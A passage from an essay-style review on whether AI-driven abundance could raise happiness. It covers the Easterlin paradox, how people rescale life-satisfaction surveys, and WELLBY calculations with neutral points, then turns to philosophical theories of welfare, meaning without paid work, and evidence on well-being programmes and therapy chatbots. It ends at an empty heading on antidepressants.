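The constant in Easterlin and O'Connor's regression is 0.014, so a country with no economic growth would still be expected to gain 0.14 points a decade. This gain could reflect anything that improved life in many countries regardless of how fast they grew, such as better medicine. Some benefits of AI might spread the same way. A cheap treatment for depression that reached every country at once would raise the constant and leave γ at zero, so the paradox would still hold even though technology had made the whole world happier.

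Easterlin argued that people adapt less to health and family life than to income, and that governments can raise happiness through full employment and social safety nets. In China, one of the main examples, life satisfaction fell in the 1990s, when state firms shed workers and public welfare shrank, even though the economy was booming. It recovered after the government restored some of that security. Oparina and colleagues also describe Easterlin and O'Connor's study of ten European countries over 35 years, in which happiness rose more where welfare became more generous, but not where GDP grew faster.

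Ten countries is a small sample, and countries that expand welfare may also improve in other ways. Founders Pledge tested the argument by replacing growth in the Gallup regression with improvements in health, pollution or safety nets. None had a larger positive effect than growth, and the estimated effects for pollution and safety nets were negative. The safety-net data were so sparse that this is very weak evidence against Easterlin, but the results show that the method used to dismiss growth would also be grounds for dismissing some of the alternatives.

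The studies of individuals strengthen the case for jobs and safety nets because they found that many people do not adapt to unemployment. If AI made a country much richer but left many people without work or a secure income, China in the 1990s would be a better precedent than the Swedish lottery.

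## Whether flat survey answers mean flat feelings

The national data on growth and happiness are all answers on a scale, so the main alternative to the hedonic treadmill as an explanation of flat scores is rescaling. People may feel better as life improves but also raise their standard for what counts as a 7.

A teacher whose pupils write better essays every year might still give them an average of 7 out of 10. She may have become harder to please, or she may enjoy the essays more than ever but mark them more strictly.

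### Two equations that give the same answers

In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) write the two explanations as equations. Let c be a person's circumstances, a their aspirations, h how satisfied they feel, and f the way they turn that feeling into a number.

Hedonic treadmill: answer = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: answer = f(h(c), a)

In the treadmill account, feelings depend partly on aspirations, so people whose aspirations rise become less satisfied with the same life. In the rescaling account, feelings depend only on circumstances, and aspirations affect only the number people choose.

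Surveys of current satisfaction cannot show whether aspirations change how people feel or only how they answer. In the model of aspirations, people feel s + β(c − a) and report it. If they instead feel s + βc and subtract βa when they choose a number, they still report s + β(c − a). Surveying more people, or for longer, would not reveal the difference.

To show what rescaling does to an answer, Prati and Senik use the formula

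answer = (h − k) / d

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since a starting year and d is how many times as long the scale has become. Take a woman whose satisfaction is 8 on the old scale. If the best life she can imagine improves by a tenth while the worst stays the same, d is 1.1 and she reports 8/1.1, or about 7.3. If the best and worst lives she can imagine both improve by two points, k is 2 and she reports 6. In both cases she feels exactly as satisfied as before.

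People have some reason to answer like this, because a common version of the question describes 10 as the best possible life and 0 as the worst. Prati and Senik also asked 1,627 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in the past five years. It had risen for 42% and fallen for 20%. Many people therefore notice rescaling in themselves, though these figures don't show how much it changes their answers.

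### Correcting the trend with remembered satisfaction

In 1959 the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked Americans where their lives stood on a ladder from 0 to 10 and where they had stood five years earlier. Gallup repeated both questions in some years up to 2008. Prati and Senik assume that people rate the past on today's scale, so if people now give a past year a lower rating than they gave it at the time, the scale has probably moved.

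In 1959–63, Americans rated their lives at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68, they rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Prati and Senik add 0.12 to the remembered figure to allow for faulty memory, so Americans now gave 6.04 to a life they had once rated 6.59. If the whole scale had shifted, it had moved up by 0.55, and 6.81 on the new scale was equivalent to 7.36 on the old one. If it had stretched from a fixed bottom, it was 9% longer, and 6.81 was equivalent to 7.43. Prati and Senik calculate both versions because the answers aren't enough to estimate the stretch and the shift together.

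Repeating this for nine five-year steps gives 12.7 for 2004–08 if the scale shifted and 17.2 if it stretched, both measured on the 1959 scale, which had a maximum of 10. The table compares these results with others Prati and Senik obtained in the same way.

| Case | Change in reported satisfaction | Corrected change, if the scale shifted | Corrected change, if it stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | +0.52 | +6.09 | +10.62 |
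| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | +0.08 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | +0.12 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | +0.01 | −2.00 | −1.40 |
| Birth of a child, Germany, 1985–87 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The small rise in Americans' reported satisfaction may not be real, because it coincides with switches between survey series. Over the same period, income per person almost tripled, and an index of income, life expectancy, schooling and democracy rose by half. With the correction, satisfaction grew at a comparable pace, and the Easterlin paradox disappears from the American data.

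The correction can also lower the scores. German and French answers rose slightly in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, although major depression and anxiety became about 25% more common worldwide. Looking back from 2022, Germans rated 2020 well below 2019. Prati and Senik suggest that the pandemic lowered people's idea of the best possible life that year, so an ordinary life seemed closer to the top. Ukrainians rated their lives at about 4.7 on average both in 2018 and during the war, but in 2023 they remembered their 2018 lives as a 6.6.

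Having a child lowered Germans' reported satisfaction but raised their corrected satisfaction, although only the gain in the stretched version was statistically significant. This would help explain why people choose to have children even though children seem to make them less happy. But the result depends on memory being nearly accurate. If the average memory error were 0.24 instead of 0.12, one version would show a gain of 0.08 and the other a loss of 0.05. If it were 0.6, both versions would show clear losses.

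### Remembering a feeling or working it out

The method assumes that people remember how satisfied they were. Easterlin thought they instead recall their circumstances, especially their income, and judge them by what they want now. Someone who was content in a small flat at 25 and now owns a house may rate their satisfaction back then as a 5, though they answered 7 at the time, because they are imagining how they would feel if they moved back.

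Rising aspirations would produce the same gap between remembered and reported satisfaction. In the model of aspirations, a person's answer at the time was s + β(c_then − a_then). If Easterlin was right, they now rate the same year as s + β(c_then − a_now). The difference, β(a_now − a_then), is the effect of higher aspirations. Prati and Senik's method treats that difference as a change in the scale and adds it to the trend. If aspirations followed income, the corrected line would rise with income even if nobody had felt any better. Its resemblance to GDP is therefore not evidence against the treadmill.

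An earlier paper by Prati and Senik, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), found some evidence against Easterlin's account. British people who overstated how much their satisfaction had improved in the past year did not have larger income rises than other people. But Easterlin was writing about periods of five years or more, and income is only one of the circumstances people might use to reconstruct the past.

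The same paper attributes the gap to memory, which is a bigger problem for the later method. A typical woman in the British data who answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 two years running had a 34% chance of saying that she had become more satisfied. If she answered 3 both years, that chance was 4%, and she had a 34% chance of saying that she had become less satisfied. Prati and Senik later found the same pattern among more than 60,000 adults in four countries, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*. Most Americans are fairly satisfied, so they would tend to exaggerate their progress, while Ukrainians in wartime may have exaggerated their losses.

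The 2026 method uses a single memory error for everyone. Prati and Senik estimated it by asking the same Americans about their satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, reasonably assuming that people's standards hardly change in that time. On average, people remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. A similar exercise in South Africa gave an error of about 0.45, so the error varies between populations.

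The method also requires the average error to be the same after five years as after two weeks. To check, the researchers asked 557 people in Britain what their income had been one and two years before, and found almost the same average error for both. But people can look up or work out their past income, so this is weak evidence of how well they remember a feeling after five years.

In the version where the scale shifts, the corrected trend is the sum of how much better off people say they are than five years before, minus the memory error at each step. Americans report an average improvement of about 0.8 points per step, so an error of 0.12 removes a small part of the gain and an error of 0.8 would remove all of it. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found that satisfaction rose, but at 0.6 the gain shrinks from 6.1 points to about 1.8.

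A gain of 6.1 points is also hard to believe, since it is nearly as large as today's gap between Afghanistan and Finland. Over the period, the natural log of American income per person rose by about one unit, which would add only 0.7 points at the rate found among Swedish lottery winners. Longer lives and better schooling surely helped, but they would have to account for most of the gain.

Prati and Senik say that using uncorrected answers assumes no rescaling, that using their corrected figures assumes no adaptation, and that the truth is probably in between. They don't claim that American happiness doubled. A Financial Times article quoted on the Wellbeing Research Centre's page *Dr Alberto Prati* is less careful, using the result to argue that life satisfaction keeps rising with GDP even in rich countries.

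The researchers also tested whether the corrected scores fit people's lives better. Events such as marriage and job loss explain about 1% of yearly changes in Germans' reported satisfaction, and 1.5 to 2 times that share of the corrected changes. In a British sample, the share rises from 3% to at least 10%. But we would expect the same result if Easterlin is right, because people who work out their past satisfaction from their circumstances will be especially sensitive to changes in those circumstances. Predicting what people do next is a better test. The corrected changes were better at predicting who would marry or have a child in the following year, but no better at predicting who would find a job.

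### Other evidence of rescaling

Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, also used memories, but more cautiously. Instead of recalling a number, British panel members had said only whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year earlier. Kaiser found that events usually move people's feelings and their use of the scale in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood affect scale use particularly strongly. On this evidence, both do more harm than the reported scores show, and some of the recovery after a bereavement may be a change in how people use the scale. But the shifts were generally too small to change the sign or statistical significance of an event's effect, which gives reason to doubt that a correction should turn the loss after childbirth into a gain.

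Medical researchers have studied rescaling for longer than economists have. Prati and Senik describe research showing that people with spinal cord injuries used a quality-of-life scale quite differently over the five years after the accident. That study looked for changes in how strongly people's ratings correlated with other facts about them, so it didn't rely on memory. But this method can't distinguish people who have started rating more strictly or leniently from people who have come to value different things, such as caring less about sport and more about friends, which would be genuine adaptation.

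Differences in how people use rating scales are easier to measure than changes in one person's use over time. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, 2023) asked about 3,350 online workers to rate things that should look the same to everyone, such as the darkness of a circle, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave the circles higher numbers also tended to rate their own well-being higher. After the researchers removed random error and differences in scale use, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half. The way a person uses a scale is partly stable, so some of what looks like a high set point may be a habit of giving high ratings.

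The adjustment barely changed how life satisfaction differed between demographic groups, though it changed several results for anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that changes in scale use over time could look like adaptation. Asking people to rate the same circles every few years could help detect such changes without relying on memory. But it would miss the kind of change that matters most here, because a person's idea of the best possible life can improve without changing how dark a circle looks.

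Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to study how people choose a number on a life satisfaction scale (*Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*). They question the usual assumptions that the steps of the scale are equal, that different people use it in the same way, and that each person's use of it stays the same over time.

If people had only started grading their lives more strictly, their life satisfaction should return to normal but their moods should not. Clark and Georgellis (2010) found in *Back to Baseline in Britain* that people adapted completely to most life events, apart from unemployment, and that the pattern was very similar on a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning. In Australia, moods returned to normal within two years of every good event. This is fairly good evidence that adaptation is real, because questions about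 particular moods and abilities leave less room for a changing ideal than a ladder that ends at the best possible life.

Even so, a question about recent moods relies a little on memory. *Are retrospective assessments means of people's experiences?* (2022) compared people's later summaries of their feelings with reports they made at the time, and found bias in some people but not in others. Asking people at random moments what they feel avoids relying on memory. Fifty years of such answers would be the best evidence on whether growth had improved everyday feelings, but Cantril's interviewers did not collect them.

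Rescaling also doesn't easily explain differences between countries. If Finns and Afghans each judged their lives by what was possible at home, their answers should be much closer together than they are. If everyone used the same worldwide standard, a country's scores should rise when its economy grows unusually fast, but Easterlin argues that they generally don't. A mixture of the two standards could fit the data, but nobody has shown that it does.

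### What AI's benefits would look like in surveys

Suppose AI made everybody ten times as rich and survey answers stayed flat. People would feel no better if the treadmill explained this, but they might feel much better if rescaling did. Some or all of *b*, the effect of comparison with others, could be an effect on how people grade their lives. Other people's wealth would then raise a person's idea of the best possible life without making their own life feel worse. If that were true of all of *b*, everyone would gain as much as a lottery winner does, about 1.7 points for a tenfold rise in income, while survey answers stayed flat.

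A large improvement could even look like a decline. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical person who rates their life 8 out of 10. An experience shows them that life can be far better than they had thought, and they now rate the same life 8 out of 50. If AI then raised their well-being from 8 to 12, they would report 12 out of 50, or 2.4 out of 10. The example is extreme, but AI could plausibly change people's idea of a good life faster than it improved their lives.

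Surveys could miss losses in the same way. If AI took away something most people valued, such as useful work, they might lower their idea of the best possible life and keep giving the same answers, as Ukrainians did during the war. Steady scores would then be poor evidence that the change had not harmed them.

Prati and Senik recommend that surveys ask people every year how satisfied they are and how satisfied they were a year ago. They also recommend asking at least once how satisfied people were two weeks ago, to estimate the memory error. Gallup brought back its question about the past in 2023. Asking more people these questions before AI changes their lives would make later answers easier to interpret. Surveys would also need to ask people how they feel at the moment, because Easterlin's objection applies to anything they remember.

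## Welfare gains that would survive a fixed set point

Suppose that when reported happiness stays flat, actual happiness does too, and that no change in circumstances can lift people above a fixed baseline for long. Then abundance could not make a comfortable person lastingly happier. But AI might still let her live longer, free other people from the hardship that keeps them below their baseline, and supply things worth having even if they make nobody happier.

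### Longer lives

People can adapt to better circumstances and lose the gain in happiness, but they keep any extra years of life. To compare the two kinds of gain, researchers multiply how good a life is by how long it lasts. Their unit is the point-year, often called a WELLBY, which is one point on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. They also need a neutral point, the level at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone, because a year at that level adds nothing.

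welfare over a life = (rating − neutral point) × years

With a baseline of 7 and a neutral point of 2, an 80-year life is worth 5 × 80 = 400 point-years. Living to 120 at the same baseline would add 200 point-years, two and a half times the 80 added by a permanent one-point rise over an 80-year life. Even a one-point rise is optimistic, because at the rate the Swedish lottery study found for happiness, a tenfold rise in income would bring only 0.7 points.

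These figures depend heavily on the neutral point. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) lists eight estimates, which run from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The lowest comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who said where on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from 101 people, probably British, who gave the lowest level they would accept for living another year. The wording of the question matters a great deal. In a British pilot survey, people gave an average of 1.26 when asked where life stops being worth living, and 5.30 when asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. The figure of 2, which the British Treasury's guidance cites, comes from an unpublished study of 75 people.

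| Neutral point | 80 years at 7 | 120 years at 7 | 80 years at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 840 | 640 |
| 0.56 (lowest estimate) | 515 | 773 | 595 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 480 |
| 2.82 (average estimate) | 334 | 502 | 414 |
| 5 | 160 | 240 | 240 |
| 6.05 (highest estimate) | 76 | 114 | 156 |

The extra point of happiness adds 80 point-years wherever the neutral point is, while the extra 40 years add 40 × (7 − neutral point). The longer life therefore adds more if the neutral point is below 5, and the happier life adds more if it is above 5.

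Dupret and Plant see problems at both ends of the range. If the neutral point is 5, extending the lives of the many people who rate theirs below 5 would harm them. If it is 0, no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony. They suggest that the right neutral point may depend on what welfare is. Someone who thinks welfare is happiness has good reason to choose 5 on a happiness scale, if 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks it is life satisfaction might let people decide for themselves, and most surveys that ask when life is worth living or better than death give figures nearer 2. So if happiness is what counts, as the people most likely to accept the set-point argument think, 40 more years may be worth no more than one extra point.

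The choice of neutral point can even change whether the world appears to be making progress. Layard and Oparina (2021), in *Living long and living well*, score death as 0 and calculate that welfare rose from 369 to 374 point-years per person between 2006–08 and 2017–19. Life expectancy rose by 3.7 years over that period, while average ratings hardly changed. Moving the neutral point to 2 takes 2 points off every year of life, which lowers the contribution of the extra 3.7 years by 7.4 point-years and turns the gain of 5 into a loss of about 2.

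People would probably get used to living to 120, but this would not reduce the calculated gain, which assumes only more years at a rating of 7. A more serious worry is that the extra years would be worse than the others. In West Germany, a man of 60 could expect to live about four years longer in 2010 than in 1985, but life satisfaction in the last five years of life fell by almost a point. Losing one point for five years removes 5 point-years. Four more years at a rating of 6 add 16 point-years if the neutral point is 2, which is a net gain, but only 4 if it is 5, which is a net loss. If people spent the years from 80 to 120 in poor health at a rating of 4, those years would add 80 point-years with a neutral point of 2, instead of the 200 they would add at a rating of 7.

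Some philosophers would reject the calculation altogether. Plant and McGuire's *The Elephant in the Bednet* describes the main views about what makes death bad. Deprivationists hold that death is bad because it takes away the good years a person would have had, which is what the calculation assumes. Epicureans hold that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, since nothing can be good or bad for someone who does not exist. They add that nobody regrets not existing before their birth. On this view, 40 more years are no benefit to the person who lives them. Few people accept that conclusion, though some accept a milder version that gives living well more weight than living long.

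On a third view, the time-relative interest account, how bad death is for someone depends on how closely they are connected, through memories, plans and character, to the person they would have become. Its defenders mainly use it to explain why an infant's death may be less bad than an older child's. If these connections matter, a 40-year-old may also have a weaker interest in being alive at 115 than at 50, and distant years should count for less.

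Freund, Nikitin and Ritter (2009), in *Psychological Consequences of Longevity*, report that only 47% of a sample found it desirable to take a pill that would give them another 25 years, even in fairly good health. Answers about an imaginary pill are weak evidence of what people would choose if they were dying, but they suggest that not everyone sees a longer life as an obvious gain.

The calculation also counts welfare per person. If the population stayed the same size, 120-year lives would mean a third fewer births, and the total point-years lived each year would not change.

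### People held below their baseline

Taken literally, the strong version of the set-point argument implies that hardship never keeps anyone below their set point for long. The disability and unemployment studies make that very hard to believe. On Cummins's more plausible version, ending a continuing hardship would bring a lasting gain, even though no one would rise above their set point.

A great many people live with hardships of this kind:

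- **Depression:** the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that about 332 million people had it.
- **Hunger:** United Nations agencies estimated that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024.
- **Chronic pain:** in an American government survey, about 24% of adults had it in 2023, and for 8.5% it often limited their life or work.
- **Violence:** the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that about 316 million women had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner within a single year.

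These groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added up, and they do not measure how far people are below their baseline. By a rough calculation, if treatment raised everyone who has depression by two points for as long as they would otherwise have been ill, the gain would be about 660 million point-years a year. That would raise the world average by only 0.08 points, too little to notice, but each patient's gain would be nearly as large as the gap between Finland's average rating and the world's.

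Layard and Oparina add up point-years without giving extra weight to misery, because they regard the choice of weights as an ethical question on which people differ. Anyone who thinks a point matters more to someone at 3 than to someone at 7 should place a higher value on relieving misery than this calculation implies.

Pain relief also makes a longer life more valuable. If the neutral point is 2, 40 more years are worth 40 point-years to someone in severe pain who rates their life at 3, and 200 if relief raises that rating to 7. If the neutral point is 5, the extra years at 3 would be worth −80, so extending the person's life without treating the pain would make them worse off.

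It can be hard to tell whether someone is below their baseline or has a low one. A man who becomes depressed after an injury has an earlier level to return to. A woman who has been depressed since she was twelve may not, in which case treatment would raise her baseline. Existing treatments relieve depression and pain for some people but not all, and better ones are among the more plausible benefits of AI. Hunger and violence depend more on war, politics and who holds power, so a richer world would not automatically end them.

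### Richer, freer and no happier

Suppose a seamstress rates her life at 7 out of 10. Ten years later, AI has made her country rich. Her income has risen tenfold, she has learnt to read, and she could afford to leave the husband she used to depend on for money. She still rates her life at 7 and is no more cheerful than before. Whether she is better off depends on what welfare is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On their view the seamstress has gained nothing so far, though she might if her money later buys her a longer or less painful life. The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences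 they like while they float in a tank.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not it changes her mood. If the seamstress wanted to read and to be independent, she is better off. But she may now want a university degree, which she had never considered before. She is still ahead if what counts is the number of desires she has fulfilled, but she may be back where she started if what counts is the share, so rising aspirations can create a treadmill on desire theories too.

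Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and perhaps freedom, are good for people however they feel about them. On this view the seamstress is clearly better off, though her income is good only for what it lets her do. These theorists can answer the set-point argument most easily, but they have to justify the items on their list, and it is hard to say how many point-years learning to read is worth.

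Some philosophers add a fourth account, in which welfare is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) cites Wayne Sumner as an example. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues that this account is a desire theory that counts only desires about one's whole life. Either way, the seamstress has gained nothing, because her overall judgement of her life has not changed.

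### Contentment with too little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued against judging lives by how satisfied people are. People who have little often learn to want little, so their contentment is poor evidence that their situation is acceptable.

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Indian women who did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy, because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme taught them about health and nutrition, they became much more discontented, and a satisfaction survey might have recorded the programme as a failure. But they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, protected their food from flies and washed more often.

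Sen and Nussbaum were mainly concerned with deprivation, but their argument also applies to abundance. By their reasoning, people can get used to good conditions without those conditions becoming any less good, just as they can with bad ones. Flat life satisfaction would then be poor evidence that AI had done nothing for people.

Hedonists can reasonably reply that illness and the likelihood of dying young made the women worse off, since illness hurts and death ends pleasure, but that being content did not. They can even welcome the discontent as a means to clean water. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* makes the related point that one may wish people did not become immune to hardship, so that they would speak up about it, but that is a reason to value discontent for its effects.

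The case is more awkward for desire theorists, because the women had few unfulfilled desires about sanitation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats adaptation as a problem for both happiness and desire theories. A common solution is to count only the desires people would have if they were well informed. But correcting people's desires requires a judgement about which desires are reasonable, which brings desire theorists closer to an objective list.

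*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* also distinguishes kinds of adaptation. Objectivists such as Sen and Nussbaum distrust adaptation in which people lower their goals, but they should have no objection to adaptation through changes to people's surroundings. One elderly man in the study said a mobility scooter had saved his life because it let him leave his care home to visit friends in town. If AI gave disabled people tools like this, they might return to their old level of happiness and keep more of their freedom. That counts as full adaptation in a survey, but it is much better than returning to the same level by giving up the visits.

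Two recent philosophical papers argue that adaptation and rising aspirations need not be failings. Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, asks whether it is a mistake to stop being happy about something that is still good. Gregory starts from the fact that human happiness has a maximum, whereas things could always be better. If people's happiness were strictly proportional to how good things are compared with how good they could possibly be, nobody should ever be happy. If people instead reached maximum happiness when things were good to some fixed level, that level would suit some people and not others. If it were set at the life of a 14th-century labourer, almost everyone today would be near their maximum, and further good or bad news would barely affect them. If it were set at paradise, everyone's happiness would be close to zero.

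Gregory concludes that the standard for appropriate happiness should move with people's circumstances. Clean water might deserve great joy when it first arrives and much less once everyone has it, because people need room to respond to the next change. On this view, the fading of joy doesn't show that the water has become less valuable. But Gregory's argument is about whether happiness is appropriate, so a hedonist can accept it and still regard the loss of joy as a harm.

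Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, goes further with a mathematical model in which people's lives can improve while their reported satisfaction falls. People in the model invest in broadening their outlook and refining their standards, which is valuable in itself but makes them judge their own lives more harshly. The same idea fits the model of aspirations, where raising a person's aspirations by one unit lowers their happiness by β. If that increase is worth v in itself, the person is better off whenever v is greater than β.

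This explains how an education system could improve lives and still look harmful in a survey. But the result depends on personal development having value of its own, which hedonists deny, and no survey can measure v. A government could also misuse this reasoning to dismiss any fall in satisfaction as a sign of progress.

### Meaning without paid work

People who doubt that happiness is everything most often mention meaning as one of the other goods. Stevenson describes Gallup data from 132 countries on whether people said their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning. A country's income had little connection with whether people felt proud of something they did the day before, felt bored or had done something interesting.

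Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the negative link between countries' income and meaning in life disappeared once they took account of religion, since people in poor countries tend to be more religious. This counts against Marinescu's suggestion that higher incomes seem to undermine meaning. However, if getting richer makes countries less religious, adjusting for religion hides part of wealth's effect on meaning. The data also compare countries at one time, so they can't show what happens to meaning as a country gets richer.

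Within Japan, people with higher incomes do report a greater sense of *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, which the government began asking people to rate from 0 to 10 in 2024. But the link with income was much weaker than for life satisfaction, and volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more than income. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning, which is a safer conclusion than that income harms it.

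If paid work shrinks, replacing people's wages would not necessarily replace the meaning they found in their jobs. Recipients in the German cash trial reported a stronger sense of purpose, but they kept working at about the same rate as before, so the trial does not show whether money can make up for the meaning lost with a job. Unemployment often does lasting harm to life satisfaction, though that harm may come partly from stigma.

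The loss would probably vary a lot between people. Stevenson cites research showing that lower-income workers feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire, and says that highly educated workers rely more on their jobs for meaning. AI that took over dull or painful jobs might therefore increase meaning for the people who do them, while AI that took over research, law or design might reduce it.

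Stevenson compares these professionals with mid-20th-century American housewives. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the hard labour, but at first people came to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. Many women felt that the work no longer had much point, and in 1963 Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name". Part of the solution was paid work, which might not be available this time.

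In Marinescu's summary, the philosopher John Danaher identifies two ways losing work could make lives worse. If machines do everything important, what people do no longer affects the world much, so they have less to be proud of. They also have fewer chances to do something valuable for others. Marinescu thinks that attitude can overcome both problems, and gives the example of Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and enjoys his simple routine. But Hirayama's cleaning is useful to other people, which makes him an easier case than someone who cleans just as carefully after a robot has already done the job.

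Caring for children, teaching a neighbour and running a club could still be useful if people prefer humans to do them. Stevenson wants societies to give these roles more recognition before AI displaces many workers. Marinescu adds that wages push people to work, but nothing comparable pushes them towards the activities that would give their lives meaning. If the strong version of the set-point argument is right, people who failed to find such activities would still return to their usual level of happiness, so a survey of happiness alone would not detect their loss.

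## Drugs, brain stimulation, therapy and gene editing

Even the strong version of the set-point argument does not apply to changes to minds themselves. A baseline intervention is a drug, device, therapy or genetic change meant to raise a person's usual level of well-being directly.

The exception for altering minds has no clear boundary. A woman who learns in therapy to question her gloomiest thoughts has altered her mind, and so has a man who meditates every morning for ten years. Drugs, electrodes and edited genes differ from these habits only in degree, in how hard they are to reverse, how much effort they take and how precisely they can be targeted. Some drugs are easier to reverse than the effects of a childhood. Anyone who predicts that abundance will do nothing "without altering minds" therefore needs to specify which alterations they mean, because a rich society could offer everybody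 the mild ones.

An intervention has raised someone's baseline only if the gain lasts after treatment ends, or for as long as treatment continues at the same strength. Most trials recruit ill people, and returning a depressed person to their mood before the illness doesn't show that the same treatment would improve the mood of someone who was never depressed.

### Programmes for healthy people

The best evidence on healthy people concerns the mildest interventions. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials* (Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) combined 183 trials with 22,811 adults who had no diagnosed condition. Some trials taught mindfulness, which trains people to attend calmly to the present moment. Others used physical exercise, or positive-psychology exercises such as writing down three good things that had happened. The table shows gains compared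 with people who received nothing or were on a waiting list.

| Programme | Study arms | Gain in well-being (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise combined with a psychological programme | 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 |
| Yoga | 14 | 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.73 |
| Compassion training | 17 | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Mindfulness | 72 | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| Exercise | 33 | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 |
| A single positive-psychology exercise | 20 | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
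| Health or psychological education | 15 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Time in nature | 4 | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.47 |

These effects are large. At the rate that Lindqvist and colleagues found among Swedish lottery winners, a household would have to triple its income to gain 0.44 SD of life satisfaction. But this comparison overstates the programmes' relative benefit, because the winners' gain had lasted for years, while many of the trials measured well-being only at the end of the programme, and Wilkie and colleagues had too little later data to analyse. The trials also left out single-question measures such as the usual 0-to-10 rating and counted resilience as a form of well-being, so they did not measure quite the same thing as the lottery study.

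Wilkie and colleagues rated 60% of the trials at high risk of bias and only 7% at low risk. Smaller trials tended to report bigger effects, which is often a sign that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished. Dropping the weakest trials hardly changed most results, so poor trial quality probably does not explain all of the benefit. The highest figure in the table is the least reliable, because only one of its three trials compared the programme directly with doing nothing, and that programme lasted ten minutes.

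Comparing a programme with a waiting list counts any benefits of attention and hope as part of the programme's effect. *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions*, a review of online programmes for children and young adults, reports an effect on participants' mindset of 0.53 SD against a waiting list but 0.09 SD against another digital activity. The choice of comparison made no clear difference to the effect on compassion, so the bias varies. A true gain of 0.2 or 0.3 SD from a two-month course would still be impressive if it lasted.

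### Chatbots as therapists

AI already delivers therapy, one kind of baseline intervention. Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a generative chatbot, since 2019 with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. It answers typed messages in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change the behaviour that reinforces them. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a randomised trial whose participants all had a diagnosed disorder. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that after eight weeks, the chatbot users' depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and eating-disorder concerns by 19%.

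Those percentages compare users with how they were at the start. People often join a trial when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway, and the control group was a waiting list. Later evidence is less impressive. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI, in which depressive symptoms fell by 0.21 SD more than in the control groups. A stricter calculation widened the margin of error to include zero. The fall in anxiety, 0.14 SD, could have been due to chance. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias, and few followed anyone for more than three months.

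*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, another meta-analysis, covers ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds an effect of 0.40 SD on depression, but also finds no effect on anxiety. In the analysis that Yesil summarises, chatbots moderately reduced unpleasant feelings but did not significantly increase pleasant ones.

For AI, the most important comparison is between a therapy chatbot and a general one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than we would expect from either meta-analysis, even against weaker controls.

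Longer follow-up is also rare. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a 12-month trial with 400 participants. The groups ended up 0.10 points apart on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points apart on a 27-point depression scale, which are negligible differences. That chatbot gave maternal health advice and was not a therapist, so the trial tests general support better than it tests Therabot.

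Trials take a year or more to run and publish, so most published results come from models weaker than today's. Stronger models may get better results, but they also need better safeguards. The Dartmouth researchers warn that generative AI without a clinician's oversight can endanger people in a mental health crisis.

### Antidepressants, ketamine and psilocybin

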